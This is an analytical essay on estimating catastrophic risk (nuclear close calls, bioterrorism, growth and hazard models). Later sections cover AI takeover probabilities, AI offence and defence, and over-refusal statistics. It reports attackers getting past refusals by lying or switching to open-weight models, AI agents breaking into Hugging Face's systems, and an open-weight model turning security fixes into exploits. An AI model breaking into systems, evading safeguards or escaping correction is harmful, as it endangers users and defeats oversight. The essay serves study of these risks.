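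China's position is a serious obstacle to nuclear arms control. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits on its own smaller arsenal. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and is adding to them faster than any other country, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). In May 2026, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

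### What do near misses show?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) dispute the common view that this proves deterrence works, because the period includes a series of disturbing close calls. Aghlani (2015), who co-wrote that report, counts 13 between 1962 and 2002.

The most famous case occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Four Soviet submarines reached the Atlantic the week the American blockade began. According to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow. American ships dropped small explosive charges to force one of them to the surface. By some accounts, its captain believed war had started and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on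 board, helped talk him out of it.

Such a story supports two opposite conclusions. One is that the world was lucky Arkhipov was on that submarine. The other is that the safeguards worked, since some person or procedure stopped the mistake in all 13 cases.

Arithmetic can narrow the disagreement a little. Thirteen cases in 41 years is about one every three years. If each case independently had the same chance, p, of ending in nuclear use, the chance that all 13 would end without it is (1 − p)¹³.

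| Chance that one close call ends in nuclear use (p) | Chance that all 13 end harmlessly | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 6% |

None of the 13 close calls ended in nuclear use, so it is hard to believe that each of them had much more than a 20 per cent chance of doing so, but almost any lower chance would fit the record. The cases also varied greatly in how dangerous they were, and there may have been others. Conn (2016), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, warns that her longer timeline is probably very incomplete because it depends on what governments have declassified.

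Close calls are more useful for finding out how a war might start. Bennett, writing about using case studies to assess nuclear risk, argues that there are so few close calls that scholars have examined most of them in depth, and that tracing them step by step reveals how an accident or misunderstanding could lead to nuclear use. Engineers learn from aviation incidents in the same way, but aviation has also had enough accidents for them to tell whether their fixes worked.

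### Thirty-three biological attacks

*Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) used the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of terrorist incidents worldwide, as its source for the 33 attacks that Leigh cited. Those attacks killed nine people in fifty years and make up 0.02 per cent of all attacks in the database. Twenty-one took place in the United States, and a single person is suspected of most of those, so the record covers fewer than 33 independent attempts.

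The reassuring explanation for the rarity of biological attacks is that the weapons are very hard to use. *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, says there are good reasons terrorists have rarely used them, including that the agents are difficult to make. If that difficulty persists, the next fifty years might look much like the last fifty.

In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh favours the worrying reading, which accepts the same difficulty but treats it as the only thing keeping the toll low. Dolnik, a terrorism researcher, makes the related point that the lack of a mass-fatality attack with chemical, biological or nuclear materials so far does not rule one out in the future.

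Both readings assume that capability has been scarce. They differ over whether it will stay scarce, which the 33 attacks can't show. The low toll is also a poor guide to the average attack. The salad-bar poisonings in Oregon caused 93 per cent of the injuries, and the anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of the nine deaths. Over fifty years, the attacks killed an average of 0.27 people each. A 34th attack that killed 10,000 people would raise that average about a thousandfold, to 294.

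A terrorism database also leaves out what governments do. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, several times as many as all 33 terrorist attacks did combined.

### Eighty years without a catastrophe

If the hazard rate is δ per year and stays constant, the chance of getting through 80 years without a catastrophe is e^(−80δ). The highest rate that still fits a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

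e^(−80δ) = 0.05, so δ = ln(20)/80 ≈ 3.7% per year.

| Hazard per year | Chance of 80 clean years | Chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years | Clean years needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 45% | 63% | 300 |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% | 80 |

Eighty years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, a hazard rate high enough to make one almost certain within the next century. The record is even less informative if the hazard rate has changed, since forty years without a catastrophe under one set of weapons and governments may be a poor guide to the next forty.

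Extinction risk is also hard to judge from the record, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, about 450 would remain after 80 years, and historians in all of them would find no extinction in their past. At 0.1 per cent a year, about 920 would remain, and their historians would find the same. Some philosophers think survivors can still infer something about the rate, because survival is more likely when the rate is low, while others think they can't, since only survivors can ask. The problem is much smaller for disasters short of extinction. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence about the risk, though not much.

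We know far more about natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and diseases because the record is much longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied the same exponential formula to the whole history of the species. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they regard that rate as almost certainly too high. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, they conclude that the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

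They also checked whether survivorship bias could have misled them. If early humans needed a long time to develop science, then any scientist who looks back will see a long history, however dangerous the past was. In their simplest model, correcting for this at most doubles the upper bound on the extinction rate. If the extinction rate had been very high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, and their scientists would see a short history. The correction is large only if developing science takes a nearly fixed, very long time, which they find implausible.

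This reassurance doesn't extend to dangers that people have created. The human line has survived natural hazards for two million years but has lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee exists for nuclear or biological war or for human-made climate change.

### Has war declined?

The same difficulty underlies a dispute about war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined over the centuries. Homicide rates in Europe fell ten- to fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and the great powers have not fought one another directly for decades, a period historians call the Long Peace.

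The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), a study of wars over the past two thousand years. War deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that the few largest wars account for most of the total. If, hypothetically, wars ten times as deadly were a quarter as common, each tenfold step up in size would add two and a half times as many deaths as the step below it. Most expected deaths would then come from wars so rare that a short record may contain none, so the average of past wars would usually be too low. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average is considerably higher than the recorded one, and they found no clear trend in the time between large wars.

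Pinker answered that he had never claimed another great war was impossible and had discussed the heavy tail himself, so the two sides are closer on that point than the argument suggests. They still disagree about whether the decades since 1945 are evidence of a real change. Even if nothing has changed and wars on the scale of the world wars still come once a century on average, there is a 45 per cent chance of eighty years without one. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, reached a similar result with data on wars between states since 1823. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he calculated that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern.

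Pinker's case is therefore strong for homicide, which causes many deaths every year, and weak for world wars. There may still be good reasons to expect fewer great wars, such as trade, nuclear deterrence or a change in attitudes, but they need other support because eighty years of data can't confirm them.

### Ord's one in six

Past catastrophes are too few for us to estimate the overall risk by counting them, so any figure rests largely on judgement. In *The Precipice*, Ord combines separate guesses about each danger over the next hundred years into one estimate.

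| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other known human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |

If these dangers are independent, they combine to about 18 per cent, close to Ord's rounded figure of one in six. The largest figure, for AI, is the product of two guesses. In a 2020 interview, Ord put the chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20 per cent. He warns that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Lowering only the AI figure to 3 per cent would reduce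 the total to about 12 per cent.

Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 0.18 per cent a year. That is roughly 1,600 times the bound of 1 in 870,000 for natural extinction, and about 25 times even the most cautious bound of 1 in 14,000. The comparison isn't exact, because Ord also counts permanent collapse and permanent oppression, which people would survive. It still shows that nearly all of his total comes from dangers with no long record.

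Many forecasters give much lower numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which specialists in catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 6 per cent for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, was 1 per cent, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. AI researchers' estimates of the risk from AI alone are closer to Ord's. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 of them whose median answers for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

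Another objection is that killing everyone would be very hard. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. This is a good reason to be cautious about going from "billions might die" to "everyone would". Ord largely agrees about nuclear war, which is why he puts the risk from it at only 1 in 1,000. The objection is weaker for AI, since a capable system, unlike a virus or a cloud of soot, could keep looking for survivors.

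According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the philosopher David Thorstad complains that writers have mostly asserted, without much defence, the larger story around such estimates, in which humanity is in a brief "time of perils" that will end in safety. We cannot tell from the historical record whether Ord or his critics are right, because eighty years without a catastrophe would be likely either way. The chance would be 86 per cent at Ord's rate of one in six per century, and about 99 per cent at the superforecasters' rate.

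For rare catastrophes, then, we can't estimate the size of the hazard from the historical record, but we can sometimes tell whether it is rising or falling. Whatever the elasticities, the hazard rate falls when dangerous capability shrinks and defence grows, and rises when the opposite happens. From the late 1980s to about 2010, governments cut nuclear arsenals and added treaties and inspections, so on those measures the nuclear hazard fell. In 2026 the stock of usable warheads was growing and the last limits and inspections had ended, so on the same measures the hazard was rising. The direction of the biological hazard is less clear, because the ability to make pathogens and the ability to detect and treat them have both improved.

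## Does faster technological progress raise or lower total risk?

We can't tell from the historical record how large the hazard is, but a model can show whether faster progress would raise or lower the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that anyone who cares about long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster, although many people assume that slowing down is the cautious choice. Aschenbrenner made the case alone in a 2020 draft, and in *The Risks of Stagnation* he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The joint version appeared in December 2024 and was revised in December 2025. The equations and simulation figures below date from 2024. T stands for the overall level of technology, since A already means dangerous capability.

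### Less time at each dangerous level

In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on T. Each level of technology brings dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines, and δ(T) is the net result. Technology passes through every level once on its way up, so we can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(T) × (1 / speed at T) dT.

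Each level of technology contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent at that level. A level with a hazard rate of 0.002 a year adds 0.1 to the total risk if it lasts fifty years, and 0.05 if it lasts twenty-five.

People living through a speed-up may still face a higher hazard rate, because they reach dangerous levels of technology sooner. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of the 2020 draft pointed out that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, but their claim is about total risk over all time.

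If the hazard rate added up over all future time is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speed-up in technological progress doesn't change that. A permanent speed-up can help. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology, T. If T grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls as 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total finite, so catastrophe is still certain. If T grows with the square of time, the total is finite and long-term survival is possible.

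In this model, stopping technological progress forever eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard rate stays at its present level. A disaster that set technology back to 1924 would not help either. It might lower the hazard rate for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

The model does not explain why advanced technology would ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has raised the hazard rate so far, speeding it up because of this argument alone requires blind trust that the trend will reverse.

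### When safety keeps to the calendar

The argument also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where it doesn't. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while safety policies improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology moves:

δ = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2).

The total risk is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more. Raising k from below 1 to 1 or more therefore reduces the chance of survival to zero.

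Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider only a safety exponent of 2. The general formula and the table below are additional arithmetic, not theirs. If the safety exponent is m, the chance of survival is

S = e^(−1/(m − k − 1)) if m − k is greater than 1, and zero otherwise.

| Technology exponent k | Safety exponent m | m − k | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
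| 0.9 | 2 | 1.1 | 10 | below 0.01% |
| 1 or more | 2 | 1 or less | infinite | 0% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 61% |

Technology with k = 1.5 is fatal when m = 2, but when m = 3 it is exactly as safe as technology with k = 0.5 was under the slower policy. The difference between the two exponents determines the outcome. Doubling both exponents from the first row, as the last row does, makes survival much more likely. This fits the earlier result that balanced acceleration lowers risk.

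The percentages are low because the hazard rate starts at 1 per unit of time. If it instead starts at 10 per cent a century, the first two rows rise to 82 and 37 per cent, but the threshold stays at m − k = 1.

The same thing happens with steady percentage growth. Suppose the hazard rate is now 0.1 per cent a year, technology pushes it up by 2 per cent a year, and policy pulls it down by 3 per cent a year. The total risk is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and the chance of survival is 90 per cent. If policy stays the same, the chance of survival falls to 82 per cent when technology's push rises to 2.5 per cent a year, and to zero when it rises to 3 per cent.

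An AI that speeds up research while legislatures and treaty negotiators work at their usual pace would raise k and leave m unchanged.

### A planner who pays for safety

Governments can tighten safety policy when dangers grow, so a fixed schedule is too pessimistic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much of society's potential consumption to give up for safety. If x is the share that people still consume, actual consumption is C = Tx, and the hazard rate is

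δ = c × T^α × x^β,

where c is a constant. Consumption given up includes direct spending, for example on detecting pandemics, and the cost of banning risky products.

With α above zero, better technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. Survival then requires β to be larger than α. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology (T) doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves. Doubling T doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter, so together they halve it. If α and β were equal, the two effects would cancel, and the hazard rate would fall only if people consumed less. Aschenbrenner similarly warned in a 2020 draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a bigger economy adds a great deal of risk and returns to research diminish quickly.

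Survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

Once the planner starts to pay for safety, it gives up consumption until a further 1 per cent would cost as much well-being as it saves. The cost is proportional to C^(1−γ). The saving is βδV, where V is the value that the planner puts on the future. Setting the two equal gives

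δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

If γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks as people get richer, while V levels off because well-being has a ceiling. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate then falls exponentially and the total risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the numerator is constant and V grows in proportion to time, so the hazard rate falls only as 1/t. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a level above zero. Long-term survival is therefore possible only with γ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

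The hazard rate rises and then falls as a society grows richer. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot relative to the future, so the planner accepts new dangers. In a rich one, the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists have described a similar curve for pollution. Lead and CFCs followed it, but global carbon dioxide emissions have not yet started to fall.

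*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares Aschenbrenner's draft with a 2016 model by Charles Jones. In both, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and societies shift towards safety as they get richer. In Jones's model, growth competes with safety for inventors but is not harmful in itself. In Aschenbrenner's, a larger economy raises the annual risk, but faster growth can still be worth it because society gets rich enough to shift towards safety sooner.

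### What the simulation needs

The simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner starts in 1949, when nuclear war between the superpowers became possible. The hazard rate climbs to about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks around 2049. The chance of survival from now on is about 65 per cent. This corresponds to a total remaining risk, meaning the hazard rate summed over all future years, of 0.43, of which only about 0.03 falls before the peak. In the long run the hazard rate declines by 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

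If technology leapt ten years ahead overnight, the risk of those ten years, about 0.011, would be removed, and the probability of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause at today's hazard rate would add 0.01 to the total hazard and lower humanity's chance of survival by only about 0.6 percentage points. The pause would improve that chance overall if safety researchers used the ten years to cut the rest of the risk by more than 2.3 per cent. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, claims that freezing progress mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe, but this is true only of a permanent freeze.

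Permanently slower growth is far more harmful in the model. If technology grew only as a fixed power of time, t^k, survival would require k above 5 under the simulation's settings. Linear progress would make catastrophe certain, because people would get rich too slowly to buy enough safety.

According to the model's equations, by about 2150 the planner is giving up roughly 70 per cent of potential consumption for safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or around 0.0001 per cent of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but the real effort is still far below 70 per cent.

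They also warn that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, welcomes the paper and concludes that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk. But the model gives little support for faster progress without regulation.

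### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the time of perils will end, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. But he objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society might consume less and still know how to make a pathogen.

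Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that their new model withstands the objection. It does partly meet it, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But if we replace x with C/T, the new formula becomes

δ = c × T^(α−β) × C^β.

Since the model assumes that β is larger than α, more technology with the same consumption makes the world safer. Technology is dangerous in this model only to the extent that people use it to consume more. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies, but now to the assumption that β exceeds α. That assumption is plausible for a polluting factory, which its owner can close, but less so for published instructions for making a weapon, which stay dangerous after everyone has stopped profiting from them.

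*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an online critique of the 2020 draft, found some common objections weak and others strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of it.

### Selfish policy and slow policy

No single planner governs the world, and governments have reasons to undervalue safety. A government whose country would bear 5 per cent of the losses, for example, might give survival only a twentieth of its full value. If the simulation's planner did the same, with other settings unchanged, it would start spending on safety about a century later. By a rough calculation, the chance of survival would fall from 65 per cent to below 5 per cent.

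Faster growth would lower the total risk even under a selfish planner. Such a planner does too little to reduce risk at every level of technology, which makes survival much less likely. But its safety policy still tightens as technology advances, and faster growth shortens the time spent at each level.

If policy lags behind technology, faster growth can raise total risk instead of lowering it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner adjusts policy instantly, but we can change their equations so that policy always suits the technology of τ years ago. If technology grows at rate g, then under the simulation's settings this delay multiplies the hazard rate by about e^(1.2gτ) once mitigation is well under way. The time spent at each level of technology is proportional to 1/g, so total risk is proportional to e^(1.2gτ)/g. The table shows total risk at different growth rates relative to total risk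 at 2 per cent growth with the same delay.

| Growth of technology | No delay | 10-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% a year | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 8% a year | 0.25 | 0.51 | 2.2 |

The safest growth rate is 1/(1.2τ), where τ is the policy delay in years. With a ten-year delay it is about 8 per cent a year, and with a thirty-year delay just under 3 per cent. Governments took 22 to 36 years to control CFCs after the first warning, which would put the safest rate between about 2 and 4 per cent. These numbers depend on exponents that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose for illustration. But they suggest that if AI sped up technology and not policy, a small acceleration might lower total risk, while a large one would raise it. Shortening the delay would raise the safest growth rate.

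Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In their model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. We therefore can't tell whether AGI will be more dangerous just from knowing that it will arrive sooner.

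### People who ignore the policy

The model assumes that everyone follows the planner's decisions, but a terrorist would not. Suppose attackers add a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year that no amount of safety spending can remove. Catastrophe would then be certain eventually, although the average wait for one from this source alone would be 10,000 years. Faster technological progress would lower this risk if it produced an effective defence against the attackers, but raise it if it mainly gave more people access to weapons, as in Sotos's calculation.

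Whether faster progress raises or lowers risk depends on what speeds up. The result about acceleration applies only when it is balanced, with vaccines advancing as much as pathogen design. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research. AI is unlikely to produce balanced acceleration, because it can speed up work done on a computer much more than a clinical trial or the construction of a vaccine factory. If pathogen design depends mainly on computer work and protection depends mainly on trials and factories, faster AI progress could raise the risk even though balanced acceleration would lower it.

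### When the experiments are the danger

In all these versions, the danger is a state risk. *Book Review*, an online review of the 2020 draft, found the argument mostly true for state risks and less true for transition risks.

To model transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Suppose development goes twice as fast, so that it takes half as long. If ζ is 1, the yearly hazard doubles and the total hazard is unchanged. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by about 29 per cent.

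Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model has ζ equal to 1. If each doubling of technology carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying everyone, ten doublings carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent, whether they take a hundred years or three hundred. A reader in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* made the same point about Bostrom's urn, that drawing the balls faster doesn't change how many are black. Only stopping before the later draws reduces the risk, and Jones found that a planner does eventually stop when γ is above 1. In this model, an AI that only sped up research would bring the same total risk sooner, but it would add to the total if it carried development past the point where the planner would have stopped.

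When a planner sets policy, acceleration can lower risk even if ζ is above 1, because the planner responds to faster and more dangerous development with stricter policy. This depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new germs does. Protective equipment doesn't qualify because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates this advantage.

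The world faces both state risk and transition risk, so the safest speed may lie somewhere between the slowest and the fastest. In a hypothetical case, existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and development adds another 0.1 per cent a year when technology grows by 2 per cent a year. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard from development. The world becomes safe once technology has advanced as far as it would in a hundred years at 2 per cent growth.

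| Growth of technology | Years until safety | Hazard per year | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 0.1% | infinite | 0% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.125% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 2% | 100 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 82% |
| 4% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 8% | 25 | 1.7% | 0.43 | 65% |

The December 2025 version of the paper reaches the same general conclusion. In a passage quoted by 2PM, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate may be finite but is always above zero if there is any state risk. They add in the abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

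The safest growth rate may also be low. In the made-up case, it varies with the square root of the hazard from existing technology. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to only about 0.003 per cent a year. If that were the total state risk, the safest growth rate would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. The case for faster growth is therefore stronger for people who worry most about existing weapons than for those who worry most about future technology.

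### Is faster growth worth the gamble?

Faster technological progress can be worth pursuing even if it is more dangerous, provided the benefits are large enough. Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma* examines this trade-off for AI. According to a summary in *Faster, please!*, people who are strongly averse to risk should be very cautious about developing AI for economic gain, because even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. The reason is that their well-being has a ceiling, however rich they become. If they already enjoy 90 per cent of the well-being they could ever have, no amount of wealth can compensate for more than a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

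Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Someone who had forty years left and cared only about their own lifespan might accept up to a 50% risk of death for the chance to live eighty more years. Someone who also cared about later generations would accept much less risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They break the probability of doom into four steps: the AI arrives (p₁), takes over important decisions (p₂), and either has the wrong goals from the start (p₃) or has good goals that nobody can correct when circumstances change (p₄). This gives

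p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

With hypothetical values of 80, 50, 20 and 20 per cent, the probability of doom is 14.4 per cent. Without the last step, it would be 8 per cent, so almost half of the risk can come from an AI that seems safe at the start.

They then ask what risk of immediate extinction a planner would accept to raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. With γ equal to 1 and the future discounted at 3 per cent a year, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance. With γ equal to 2, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept only about 1 in 100,000.

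The second figure is much less reliable than it looks. The results in the March 2025 version of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* fit its formulas only if people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the ratio is about nine. With that ratio, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6 per cent instead of 1 in 100,000. That is still below many published estimates of the danger, including Ord's 10 per cent for AI, but it makes the decision much closer. Growiec and Prettner revised the paper in April 2026.

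They also assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over, because human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They describe a middle path, in which people keep control of the AI and growth speeds up without exploding, but their calculation sets growth without a takeover at the historical rate of 1.75 per cent. If growth could reach, say, 4 per cent with people in control, the alternative to a takeover would be better, and the planner would accept less risk.

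In the scenario that differs most from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, the AI in charge has fixed values and does nothing about the side effects of growth. The hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, multiplied by a constant ε. Eventual extinction is certain, and under a simplifying assumption about starting consumption, humanity's expected remaining time is

√(π/(2εg)) years.

If ε is 0.001, for example, this is about 177 years at 5 per cent growth and 72 years at 30 per cent. Growth makes people richer here too, but nobody spends the extra wealth on safety.

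## How can AI assistants help those who cause harm and those who prevent it?

Faster progress makes people safer mainly when protection speeds up along with danger. People who cause harm and people who prevent it can both use AI assistants, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that attackers and defenders in computer security are both using AI more. But using AI equally wouldn't necessarily help both groups equally, because they lacked different things to begin with.

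### Knowledge, cost, speed and labour

An assistant can explain what its user doesn't know, make a task cheaper, make it faster, or do it outright.

Knowledge matters most to beginners. In Sotos's model, advice that lets them grow a dangerous germ raises both the number of people able to attack and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Attackers gain most when they lack only knowledge. Many tasks also take hands-on skill, which limits how much advice helps, so researchers have run a laboratory trial with novices instead of relying on written tests. Defenders also gain most when they are beginners, such as the staff of a small clinic who need to set up safe backups without a security team.

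Lower costs make some attacks worthwhile that weren't before. Suppose a fraudster spends $20 of effort on a convincing personal letter to each target, and one target in a thousand pays $10,000. The average return is $10 a letter, so the fraud loses money. If an assistant cuts the cost to $1, the fraud makes $9 a letter, and it becomes profitable to target people who weren't worth defrauding before. Lower costs also help defenders protect things that were too expensive to protect, such as old software that nobody would pay an expert to check.

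The effect of speed depends on which side gets faster. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) measures the defender's speed advantage by comparing how quickly defenders detect an intruder with how quickly the intruder gets past each defence. In a simple example, an attacker who must get past ten defences, against a defender who detects attacks twice as fast as the attacker gets through, has a one-in-three chance at each defence and about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing all ten. If the attacker doubles in speed, the chance at each defence rises to a half, and the chance of passing all ten rises to about 1 in 1,000. This is as bad for the defender as facing 58 times as many attacks, but six more defences would make up for it.

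It is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more, since many methods of attack and defence are already fast. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve large transfers or by locking an account after failed logins. Attackers often move slowly because fast activity sets off alarms.

An assistant that does the work itself helps whoever is short of staff. Criminals have trouble recruiting, since any new member might go to the police. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives the example of the Conti ransomware group, which extorted money by locking victims' files. Conti had unfilled jobs that required considerable knowledge and training, so it would plausibly have mounted more attacks with more staff. Defenders gain most when an assistant does tedious work that people rarely do thoroughly, such as reading every entry in a server's logs.

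### Who has to succeed every time?

People often say that a defender has to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a network has 100 ways in, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being open, the chance that all are closed is 37 per cent. An assistant that helped the defender cut each chance to 0.1 per cent would raise that to 90 per cent, but only if the defender used it on all 100.

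Many attacks reverse this pattern because they require every step in a chain to work, so the defender has to break only one. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance at each of ten steps succeeds 11 per cent of the time. If an assistant raises each chance modestly, to 90 per cent, the attacker succeeds 35 per cent of the time, more than three times as often. But a large improvement at one step does little if another step remains nearly impossible.

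Defenders have the advantage of working in the open. They can hire specialists, buy large amounts of computing power, share what they find and apply one good tool to millions of machines. AI companies can also let them use a new model before its release. Attackers have to hide, and if they share a method widely, defenders soon learn about it.

But defenders have to make sure that a fix doesn't break anything, while an attacker whose program crashes can try again. Publishing a fix may also reveal the flaw to attackers. *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group Epoch AI's work on models that anyone can download, run and alter, describes a test of one such model, GLM-5.3. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,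 it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, says that hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as ransomware crews can.

AI companies try to shift the balance by training assistants to refuse dangerous requests and by banning users who make them. This hinders attackers, but also defenders, who may need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Suppose an assistant refuses 90 per cent of malicious requests and 5 per cent of legitimate ones, and legitimate requests are a thousand times more common. It would then refuse about 56 legitimate requests for every malicious one. An attacker can also lie about the purpose of a request or switch to an open-weight model, whose maker can't enforce safeguards after releasing it.

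Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. This shows that open-weight models are useful for defence, but it doesn't show that closed models would have refused to help.

### When both sides invest more

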